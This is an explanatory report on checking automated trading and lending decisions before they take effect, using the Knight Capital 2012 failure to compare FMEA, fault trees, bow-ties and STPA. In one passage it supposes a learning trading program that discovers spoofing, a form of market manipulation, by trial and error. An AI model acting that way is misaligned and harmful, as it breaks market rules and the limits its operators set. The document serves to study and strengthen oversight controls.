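# Checking automated trading and credit decisions before they take effect

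## What can be checked before a decision takes effect

An automated financial decision is one that a computer program makes and carries out without a person approving the individual case. The program may order shares, or grant or refuse a loan. Lenders have scored applicants statistically since the 1950s, and most large exchanges moved from trading floors to computers between the 1980s and the 2000s. The newer element is machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Machine-learning models now supply many of the forecasts and scores that trading and lending programs act on.

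Automated trading and credit decisions are difficult to check mainly because they often take effect before the evidence needed to judge them is available. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, contrasts a program that drafts a memo, which a person can check before using it, with one that submits an order, which changes the state of the world. The number of chances to check a decision before it takes effect depends on the steps it goes through, which differ considerably between a stock order and a loan application.

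### The path of a stock order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 20,000 shares in a company over one day and gives the job to a broker's algorithm. The algorithm aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all the day's trades in that share, with larger trades counting for more. It splits the purchase into many small orders and spreads them over the day in line with expected trading volume. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private standards body led by market firms. Its review *AI in Trading* (2026) uses this type of algorithm as its example of a limited role for AI. Machine-learning models forecast prices and volumes, and conventional code splits the purchase into orders, schedules them and sends them.

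The path starts with data: current prices, recent volumes and the shares already bought. A program can check that the prices are up to date, that no field is missing and that two independent feeds agree. Wrong data that looks plausible will still get through. The forecasts come next, and the program can compare them with recent days and reject any that are absurd. The algorithm then computes an order, say to buy 150 shares at no more than £5.02 on a particular exchange. The program can check that the order is a purchase, that it is within the client's price limit and that it will not take the total bought past 20,000 shares.

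Before the order leaves the firm, it passes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits on price, size and total position. FMSB describes these limits as separate from the AI models, so a faulty forecast does not switch them off. The exchange applies its own limits and then matches the order with a seller. The broker can cancel the order only if the cancellation reaches the exchange before the match. After the match, the exchange will annul the trade only under narrow rules for obvious errors.

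FMSB's most detailed example, a dealer quoting foreign exchange prices, follows the same sequence but uses more machine learning. Language models turn news and analysts' reports into signals, other models predict prices, and an algorithm that improves by trial and error times trades and adjusts the prices clients receive. Automated limits again come last. The dealer keeps the language models several steps away from the market because they are slow.

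### The path of a loan application

Suppose someone applies online to borrow £8,000 over three years. The lender collects the applicant's stated income, rent and employer, and fetches a file from a credit reference agency. It can check the applicant's identity, look for missing or contradictory entries, and compare the stated income with payslips or bank records. It can also ask the applicant for clarification, while a trading program has no time for such queries.

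Fixed rules test whether the applicant is eligible and can afford the payments. A model estimates the probability of default. The lender can confirm that the applicant resembles the people whose records it used to build the model, and that rerunning the model on the same inputs gives the same score. A policy rule compares the score with a cut-off and approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a human underwriter. After an approval, the applicant reads the agreement and may notice a wrong amount or rate. Just before paying out the loan, the lender can also check the account details and look for signs of fraud.

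A lender cannot take back a loan once it has paid out the money. A UK borrower can normally withdraw from the agreement within 14 days, but the lender has no matching right and can only collect the money as it falls due. A refusal takes effect earlier, when the applicant receives it. The lender can reverse it only if the applicant appeals, and by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or gone without a loan.

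### Before release and before each decision

All the checks on these two paths examine one decision just before it takes effect. Firms can also check the whole system before they release it. Testers then have weeks to run thousands of cases, feed in deliberate faults and argue about the results, but they work with inputs they chose or took from past data. A check on a single decision uses the real input, but it can apply only the tests that somebody wrote earlier. For example, a limit of 5,000 shares per order will stop an order for 50,000, but it will allow two hundred orders of 150 shares that nobody wanted.

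Checks before release also go out of date. In FMSB's foreign-exchange case, several models update themselves on live data, so the models in use soon differ slightly from the ones testers approved. FMSB proposes testing the update process as well and adding real-time limits in proportion to the risk.

Verification means checking that a system or a decision does what its specification and the rules require. Validation means checking that the specification or model suits its purpose, for example that a credit score predicts default. A program that computes a worthless score exactly as specified passes verification but fails validation. Practitioners do not always distinguish the two terms. FMSB says that "model validation" should at least establish that outputs are reproducible, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would meet that minimum.

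A verification gap is a point where a decision takes effect before any working check could have shown it to be wrong. An alert that nobody reads is not a working check. Gaps can also arise well before the first live decision. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published examples of good and poor practice with AI. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve AI uses, and some had deployed tools before deciding who was responsible for them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists among the poor practices automated customer journeys that went live without sufficient testing. These examples show that such gaps occur, but they come without counts, so they can't be used to estimate how often.

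Sisodia proposes a grid for deciding how much a firm should hand over to a program, given such gaps. One axis combines the consequence of a decision with how hard it is to reverse, and the other is the strength of independent verification. Under this grid, only decisions that are minor, reversible and easy to verify should run automatically, within limits. The grid is not a regulatory standard, and small stock orders fit it awkwardly because each one is minor but the broker can reverse almost none of them. Automating them is reasonable because their total is capped.

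### Three senses of "correct"

Calling a decision correct may mean that it followed the specification, was lawful, or turned out well. The fund's order followed its specification if it respected the price limit and the schedule. It was lawful if it broke no market rule. It turned out well if the fund paid a good price. A loan can comply fully with the lender's policy and the law and still end in default.

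Before a decision takes effect, a firm can determine whether the decision follows the specification and the law by comparing it with those texts, which already exist, at least where they are precise. Whether the decision will turn out well depends on later events, so the firm can only estimate the probability beforehand.

Suppose the lender earns £900 if the borrower repays and loses £5,000 on a default, and its model puts the chance of default at 4%. The expected gain is 0.96 × £900 − 0.04 × £5,000, or £664, and lending remains worthwhile up to a default probability of about 15%. Approval is therefore the right decision on this evidence. One in 25 such borrowers will still default, and no check on a single application will identify which ones. The lender can test the 4% estimate only on a group. Among 1,000 borrowers with that score, it should expect about 40 defaults, and anything from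 roughly 28 to 52 would be consistent with the model if borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, so the range becomes much wider.

Some legal rules are as precise as any specification, such as a ban on lending to minors. Others apply to patterns that appear only across several decisions. FMSB describe a hypothetical trading program that learns by trial and error to place large orders and quickly cancel them, because doing so helps its other orders to trade. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. Each order might pass every limit on size and price, and only a check across the sequence would expose it. Discrimination in lending may likewise be visible only across many applicants. Where a legal standard requires judgement, a firm can document a defensible view in advance, but a court may later disagree.

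### How quickly the outcome is known

| | Stock order | Personal loan |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a check on the single decision | Less than a millisecond in the fastest systems | Seconds if automatic, days if an underwriter looks |
| Point of no return | The match on the exchange | Payment to the borrower |
| First sign of how it turned out | Seconds later, from the next prices | One to three months later, from missed payments |
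| Usual verdict | The same day or within days | Default recorded over a year or more |

Trading orders are matched too quickly for human review or any other slow check, so each order has to be checked by simple arithmetic against limits that people set beforehand. Errors also multiply before anyone can react. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and a person needs ten seconds to notice and stop it, 10,000 orders go out. But the high volume of trades also provides evidence quickly. A broker that releases a new algorithm with very small limits can compare thousands of its trades with market prices by the end of the first day. This shows how well the algorithm executes trades, but it can take years to tell whether the underlying strategy makes money, because those results are noisier.

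A lender, by contrast, has time to examine an application properly but must wait to learn whether the loan is repaid. Lenders commonly treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, and they often count defaults over the first 12 months or longer. A lender that makes 200 loans a day with a new model will have made 73,000 of them before the first day's loans are a year old. Early arrears give it some evidence sooner. The data used to build the model is older still, because the lender had to wait for the outcomes of those loans too, and the economy or the mix of applicants may have changed since. The lender never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

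This difference in delay matters to a current argument about how to check complex models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that bankers and insurers at the Bank's meetings in late 2025 doubted that validation could keep depending on understanding a model's inner workings. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. FMSB argue similarly that a firm can measure a forecast's accuracy after the event even if nobody can explain what drove it. This argument is fair for a price forecast, which can be checked against the market almost at once, but much weaker for a credit score, because a lender may use a bad model for a year before the outcomes reveal the problem. A lender therefore has more reason to want to know how its model works.

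### How much is automatic now

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. The firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that they were designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous cases. Only 2% of all AI uses made decisions fully autonomously.

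On 26 October 2026, the two regulators published a new survey about agents, which are language-model systems that take several steps and use tools to complete a task. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents. About 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to use them within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

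The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 do not show a steady trend, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms, about two of the 105. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions that the respondents and questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Counting firms gives a small firm the same weight as a large one. The ten largest respondents hold 62% of the systems that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

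Neither figure measures the share of financial decisions that programs make, which must be far higher. An automatic system counts as one use however many decisions it makes in a day, and an order-splitting algorithm or a scorecard built on fixed rules may not count as AI at all. FMSB reports that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. It also says that people still supervise the AI in those processes, which in practice means that they watch a stream of orders and can stop it, but do not approve each order.

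IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) covers a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 299 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions and 76% expected AI to make such decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. About 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset boundaries. SAS and Microsoft, which were partners in the research, sell software for this market. The executives' forecast is weak evidence about 2031, but the lack of kill switches deserves more weight because the banks were reporting their current practice.

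Few figures show how often checks stop a wrong action in time. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (EY, 2026) gives some, from a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders across all sectors. Among organisations that reported a wrong action by an agent, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery across most of their agents had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of those without. Nearly a quarter of the better-equipped group had therefore let at least one take effect. EY, a consultancy that advises on such controls, notes that the link between the controls and stopping wrong actions is a correlation. The answers are self-reported, EY did not measure how severe the wrong actions were, and the better-equipped group is only 6% of the sample.

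## Finding the steps nobody checks: four risk methods applied to Knight Capital

Finding out which check was missing when a particular action went wrong requires studying that failure in detail, because survey figures such as EY's don't include this information. Few failures in automated trading have as detailed a public record as the one at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading, because a technician had not installed new software on one computer.

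Engineers in aviation, defence and other hazardous industries have methods for finding unchecked steps before an accident. Four common ones are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the fault tree, the bow-tie diagram and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Applying them to Knight reveals overlapping but different sets of missing controls.

### What happened on 1 August 2012

Most of the public facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It concerns a routing program called SMARS, which received customers' orders, known as parent orders, from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges.

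In 2003 Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left the code on its servers, where other software could still activate it. A counter had added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

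In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. Its programmers wrote router code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had formerly activated Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

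From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages as they arrived. Nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

After the open, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

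Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight.

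Knight settled the case without admitting or denying these findings. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post by a web-operations engineer on the blog Kitchen Soap, argues that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem, which is meant to explain how an event happened. This criticism is fair, because the SEC was establishing that Knight had broken the SEC's rule on brokers' market access. It therefore recorded the missing controls thoroughly but did not explain why the technicians expected removing the new code to help.

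### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, analysts write down how it could fail, what might cause the failure, what the effect would be and how anyone would notice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page for defence projects, describes this as a bottom-up approach whose results go into a table. Analysts can also rank the failures in the table by probability and consequence.

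One row for Knight would cover the step "copy the new code to all eight servers". The failure is that the technician misses a server, and the effect is that flagged orders start old code. The detection column would be blank, which shows that a control is missing. That control could be a second technician's review or a program that compares the code on all the servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the accident. Another row would cover the router itself. If it fails to register that an order has been filled, it sends too many child orders, and again nothing detects this. The missing control is a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.

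In Knight's own reviews, compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the $12 million penalty, one of its officials said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component in each of their systems malfunctioned, which is the question an FMEA team asks in each row of its table.

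Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice). They multiply the three scores and deal with the largest products first. Suppose a team at Knight had scored the missed server 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 6 for detection, giving a product of 60. Suppose it had also scored late trade confirmations, a frequent nuisance to customers, at 3, 5 and 4. Their product is also 60, so they would have the same priority as a failure that could ruin the firm.

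Critics object that the scores are only rankings. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is 3.3 times as bad, so the product has no definite meaning. The product can also rank a trivial problem above a serious one. If both failures become one point harder to detect, the missed server rises to 70, but the late confirmations rise to 75.

Defenders usually reply that the product of the three scores is a rough aid for deciding what to discuss first, and that a competent team examines every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 whatever its total. The car industry's joint FMEA handbook of 2019 replaced the product with priority tables that put severity first. Putting severity first deals with the ranking problem if the team follows the rule, but the scores for a rare software error are still little more than guesses. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements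 to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of attempts to automate the method, lists insufficient failure data as a limitation, particularly for systems at an early stage. It also reports that language models estimate the three scores inconsistently and that people need to validate the results.

A more serious weakness of FMEA in a case like Knight's is that analysts consider one failure at a time. Old code on one server does nothing unless an order activates it, a reused flag is harmless if all eight servers have the new code, and a misplaced counter is harmless if nobody runs Power Peg. Moving the counter and reusing the flag were not failures, since the programmers did what they intended. Power Peg might not have appeared in the table, because nobody used it anymore. A careful analyst could have added it, but nothing in the method would have prompted them to.

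### Fault trees and shared causes

To build a fault tree, analysts start from the accident and work backwards. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), which covers hazard analysis for centres that control ships remotely, describes the method as a top-down search for combinations of faults that lead to one undesired event. Analysts join causes with AND where the event needs all of them, and with OR where any one is enough.

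For Knight, the event at the top could be "the firm builds up a position far beyond its capital". It requires all six of these conditions:

- Power Peg is present on a live server.
- A flagged order reaches that server.
- The counter no longer stops Power Peg.
- No control compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- No firm-wide capital limit blocks new orders.
- Staff do not promptly disconnect the router.

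Because AND joins all six, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident or kept it small. Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, retested it in 2005, or linked its capital limits to order entry. The tree shows the combination that FMEA tends to miss, and a firm with a small budget can see from it that it doesn't need to fix everything at once.

The first condition in the list has an OR beneath it. Power Peg could be live because the technician missed a server, or because staff removed the new code from one. Drawing that OR before the accident would have shown why the attempted repair was dangerous. But a fault tree contains only the causes its authors think of, so someone would first have had to think of the repair as a possible cause.

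Analysts can also use the tree to calculate probabilities, by multiplying them wherever AND joins independent events. Suppose Knight had required a second technician to review each installation, and each technician missed 1% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of errors, or one in 10,000.

Two people in the same firm rarely make unrelated mistakes. They may work from the same server list, and if the list omits a machine, both will overlook it. Suppose a tenth of each technician's misses come from a shared cause of this kind. Then 0.1% of all errors get past both technicians for that reason. Each technician also misses 0.9% of errors independently, so both miss the same error this way in 0.9% × 0.9% of cases, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the figure for independent checks.

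A third technician with the same list would hardly help, because the 0.1% from the shared cause would remain. Replacing the second technician's list with a program that finds every connected server and reads its code would help more. The "tenth" is an assumption, and few firms have the records to estimate their own figure. Even the 1% would take many test cases to establish. But the calculation shows that a modest overlap can account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

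Knight had a different sort of shared cause. Its main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place. When volumes were high, PMON fell behind and its reports became inaccurate, so the flood of orders that staff needed it to reveal also made it unreliable.

Some safety engineers reject the multiplication altogether for software. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that such probabilities make sense only if failures are random, and that software and human failures are not. The eighth server, for example, mishandled every flagged order it received, rather than a small percentage of them. A firm might still use its installation records to estimate how often technicians miss a server, but it has no comparable way to estimate the chance that a particular piece of code is wrong.

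### Bow-ties and the time it takes to stop

A bow-tie diagram puts the moment of lost control in the middle. Its possible causes fan out to the left and its consequences to the right, and analysts mark on each line the barriers that should interrupt it. At Knight the middle event is that the router produces orders no customer needs. The barriers on either side were in this state:

| Barrier | Position | State on 1 August 2012 |
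|---|---|---|
| Second check of the installation | Left | Missing |
| Deletion or retesting of Power Peg | Left | Missing |
| E-mails about the error | Left | 97 sent, nobody acted |
| Comparison of orders leaving and entering the router | Right | Missing |
| Price cap, 9.5% from the best quote | Right | Did not apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the open |
| Capital limit for the whole firm | Right | No automatic link to order entry |
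| PMON | Right | No alerts, and no limits on the screen |
| Procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Right | Missing |

Knight nominally had several of these barriers. A bow-tie is useful here because whoever draws it has to state whether each barrier acts by itself or needs a person to notice something. Someone watching PMON had to remember each limit to recognise that a position had passed it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but nothing blocked orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, and at that average rate the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

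The bow-tie diagram also separates controls that deal with one cause from controls that work whatever the cause. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. Stale test data and old code are separate causes on the left of the diagram, but both lead to unwanted orders, and a capital limit on the right would have restrained those orders in either case. The SEC criticised Knight for making only the changes that would prevent an exact repetition.

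Controls on the right mostly work by shortening the time losses accumulate. The expected loss is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time until the orders stop. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $51 million if it had stopped the router after five minutes, and less than $1 million if a limit had acted within five seconds.

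These figures are rough because the SEC published no minute-by-minute record, Knight realised its final loss when it disposed of the positions, and the rate probably rose when the fault spread to more servers. They are still good enough to compare controls whose reaction times differ by a factor of hundreds.

The interval that matters runs from the first wrong order to the last, including any hesitation about switching the system off. Firms often call it the time to detection, but Knight's senior staff saw the positions at the open and spent the 45 minutes on diagnosis, with the router still running. A louder alarm after 9:30 would therefore have saved little, although one that drew attention to the e-mails at 8:01 could have prevented the accident. Clear authority to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards would have saved far more.

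A bow-tie tends to make barriers look more independent than they are, because it shows them as separate marks on a line. *From latent risk to market collapse* addresses this problem with the Swiss Cheese Model, in which each layer of defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. It uses the model to explain the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The analysis is conceptual, so it helps to identify layers that might fail together but does not estimate how often they do.

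### STPA and the four types of unsafe control action

STPA grew out of the observation that a system can cause an accident while every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew this could happen, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

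Analysts using STPA first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the system's controllers, which may be programs or people, showing the commands each gives and the feedback each receives. Finally, they look for commands that could be unsafe and work out what could cause each one.

For Knight, the loss is the firm's capital and the hazard is that live orders exceed what customers have asked for. In the diagram, parent orders go into the router, child orders go out to exchanges, and reports of completed trades come back. The return path has an obvious gap. One part of Knight's order-handling system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but the router, which sent the child orders, never received that information.

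Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe and say there are no others. The table applies the four to three commands at Knight.

| Type of unsafe control action | Router: send child orders | Staff: change the code | Staff: disconnect the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A customer's order stays unfilled | The eighth server does not get the new code | The router stays connected while positions exceed limits |
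| Given when unsafe | Child orders go out after the parent order is full | Staff remove the new code while flagged orders are arriving | Staff cut off a healthy router during customers' trades |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A child order goes out before the latest trades are counted | Flagged orders start before all servers are ready | Staff act only after large positions have built up |
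| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The stream of orders continues past the customer's quantity | Installation ends after seven servers | Does not apply to a single command |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because almost any command is safe in some circumstances. Analysts then rewrite the entry as a requirement. "Child orders go out after the parent order is full" becomes "the router must not send child orders once the parent order is full". To enforce this, Knight needed to give the router feedback about completed trades and to have an independent check that compared outgoing with incoming orders in case the feedback failed.

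A cruder control would also have helped. The futures industry trade body FIA (2015) describes a limit on how many times a strategy or an identical order can be filled and re-enter the market without human intervention. If Knight had applied such a limit to each customer order, even a generous one of 1,000 executions, the 212 orders could have produced at most 212,000 executions, about 5% of the actual number.

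STPA's most distinctive result at Knight is the entry about staff removing the new code. An FMEA team looking for broken parts would probably leave it out, because the removal went as planned. An STPA team examines people's commands the same way it examines a program's, so it has to ask when changing the code would be dangerous, and can then ask why someone might do it anyway. Staff may have suspected the new code because the trouble began on its first day. The resulting requirement is that staff must disconnect the router or stop flagged orders before changing the router's code.

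STPA teams also keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists or the command seems unlikely. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. A team using it could not have dismissed the missed server by giving it a 1 for occurrence. The disadvantage is that STPA does not rank the many requirements it produces, so the team must decide by other means which to meet first.

The length of the list is a practical problem. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to organise the large amount of material an analysis generates. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts the method to machine-learning software, STPA is labour-intensive, ill-suited to rapid development and beyond the expertise of many developers. A broker that changes its router every week could not repeat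 the whole analysis each time, but it could keep the diagram of commands and feedback and re-examine the parts that a change affects. For Knight, that would have meant looking at the flag.

Evidence that the effort is worthwhile comes mostly from outside finance and partly from STPA's advocates. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Leveson and Thomas, who invented STPA and so have an interest in its success, go further. They assert that in every comparison made, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus others, at much lower cost.

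Anyone who analyses Knight today knows where to look, so a better test would use analysts who do not know what went wrong. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe such a test for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. Specialists from five aviation and space bodies applied STPA to real aircraft systems and found flaws that teams using standard methods had overlooked. They did not see which safety events had occurred with those systems until afterwards.

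This evidence is more persuasive than a retrospective analysis, but Thomas co-wrote the handbook, the project involved only about 20 FAA specialists plus experts from the other bodies, and many of its conclusions are participants' opinions. Thomas and Van Houdt also warn that STPA has limited success without training and an experienced facilitator, so a trading firm that attempts it from the handbook alone should expect weaker results than this project's.

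### Recent uses and the quality of incident data

Few published studies appear to apply these methods to a working trading or credit system. Most work from 2025 and 2026 adapts them to AI systems in general. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a version of FMEA whose failure modes include changes in data, badly calibrated models and altered interfaces between tools. It also includes organisational conditions that affect whether anyone catches a technical failure. Two of these, weak change control and unclear escalation routes, were present at Knight, which used no machine learning.

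The closest recent work on trading is *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic designs in which language models trade. The review finds no design that describes pre-trade limits or a kill switch outside the model. In fault-tree terms, a limit that the model applies to itself shares a cause with the errors it should stop, because a misleading news story could corrupt both the trade and the check. But academic prototypes often leave out the surrounding controls, so the finding does not show what trading firms do.

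The nearest parallel to a loan refusal is a wrongful denial of welfare. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA to algorithms in public administration, using the running example of a municipality that wants to prevent such denials. The four types of unsafe control action apply easily to a lender. It may fail to approve someone who qualifies, approve someone who cannot afford the payments, or decide before a corrected document arrives. The fourth type does not apply to a single decision, but it would apply to a freeze on new lending that continues after the reason for it has gone.

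The same work considers how a human safeguard might fail under operational pressure. At a lender, underwriters with too many referred applications might start accepting the model's recommendation every time. The process would still show a human review at that step, but the lender would have a verification gap. A table of components would not reveal the gap unless the analyst also asked how much time each underwriter had.

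*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STPA needs changes for systems that learn their rules, since nobody writes out their behaviour as a procedure. *RL-STPA* (2026) attempts an adaptation for programs that learn by trial and error. The early steps seem to carry over fairly easily, because an order that exceeds the customer's quantity is unsafe however the program arrived at it. Explaining why a trained model would send that order is harder. Analysts can therefore specify an external limit for a learned trading strategy with more confidence than they can predict when the strategy will need it.

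All the methods that use likelihoods also need records of past failures, and the public records for trading are poor. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok searched several databases of AI incidents in December 2024 and found that they lacked multiple algorithmic-trading incidents that had been reported in the news or on regulators' websites. The databases rely mainly on news reports and public submissions, whereas financial firms report such incidents to regulators in confidence. Firms also have reasons not to disclose incidents publicly, including protecting their trading methods.

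Gupta and colleagues propose a database that regulators would fill, with timings removed to protect firms. They tested it on 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on published ones. The test shows that analysts could search such a database for patterns, but because the incidents were invented, it doesn't show how often real incidents happen or what causes them.

Most cases that become public were too large to hide or led to a penalty. Near misses, such as a missed server that somebody noticed in time, stay inside the firm. A firm needs records of them to estimate how often its technicians miss a server or how often two of its checks fail together, and it can start collecting them without waiting for a public database. Until it has those records, an occurrence score of 1 for a rare software error is an opinion, and a low score is a poor reason to leave out a control that would limit the damage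 from any cause.

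## Testing a trading system before release

After Knight Capital moved Power Peg's counter in 2005, the function no longer stopped. Sending one order through a test system would probably have revealed the problem. A firm can test a trading program in six main ways before letting it trade at full size, starting with cheap tests on old data and ending with trades using small amounts of real money.

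The table uses the example of a firm whose program trades on company news. A language model scores each story as good or bad for the company, and ordinary code buys or sells the shares. For each test, the table lists the inputs, what would count as a pass and which errors the test would miss.

| Test | What goes in | What counts as a pass | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Past prices and news | A profit after costs that luck is unlikely to explain | How the market would react to the program's own orders |
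| Simulated market | Recorded orders, or artificial traders | Orders stay within limits and do not amplify price swings | Anything the real market does that the simulation leaves out |
| Conformance test | Sample orders and market data, exchanged with the venue's test system | Both sides interpret every message in the same way | Valid orders that nobody wanted |
| Stress test | Twice the recent peak of messages and trades | Nothing fails, and the controls keep up | Faults that have nothing to do with volume |
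| Shadow running | Live data, with no orders sent | The same decisions as in the test system, made in time | Whether the orders would trade, and at what price |
| Staged release | Live data and real orders, within small limits | Trades and costs match the forecasts before each increase | Problems that appear only at full size or in rare conditions |

EU law makes some of these tests compulsory. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, a firm must define how it develops and tests trading algorithms before it releases or substantially updates one, and somebody chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must test for this in an environment separate from the live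 one. The testing articles are meant to protect the market, so they do not require a strategy to make money. They also do not mention backtests or shadow running.

The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were complying. Most understood their obligations well, but their compliance varied significantly, even after the FCA allowed for differences in size and complexity. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the regulator used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm's senior staff) with two of the ten.

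### Backtests and luck

A backtest gives the program past prices and news in the order in which they arrived, records the trades it would have made and subtracts the costs. The result depends heavily on how strictly the developers reproduce what the firm could have known and done at the time. For example, Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, starts with 3.1 million US news items and keeps 973,481 after removing repeated stories and stocks that would have been hard to trade. Simulated trades occur only after the news was available, incur costs of 0.05% and cannot exceed a fixed share of a stock's daily volume. The backtest also includes the returns of companies that later left the market, because testing only surviving companies overstates the returns of almost any strategy that buys shares.

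Even a careful backtest will mislead if developers try many strategies and keep the best one. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. A strategy whose expected return is no higher than the risk-free rate has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by chance. The standard deviation of the measured annual ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years of data. For five years this is about 0.45, so a single strategy of this kind has only about a 1.3% chance of a measured ratio above 1.

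A developer who tries 45 such strategies should expect the best of them to show a ratio of about 1. With 1,000 strategies, the expected best is about 1.45. The general formula is:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here SR₀ is the expected best ratio, N is the number of strategies and σ is the standard deviation of their ratios, which is 0.45 in this example. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The bracketed term is about 2.24 for 45 strategies and 3.25 for 1,000. The formula assumes that the strategies are independent.

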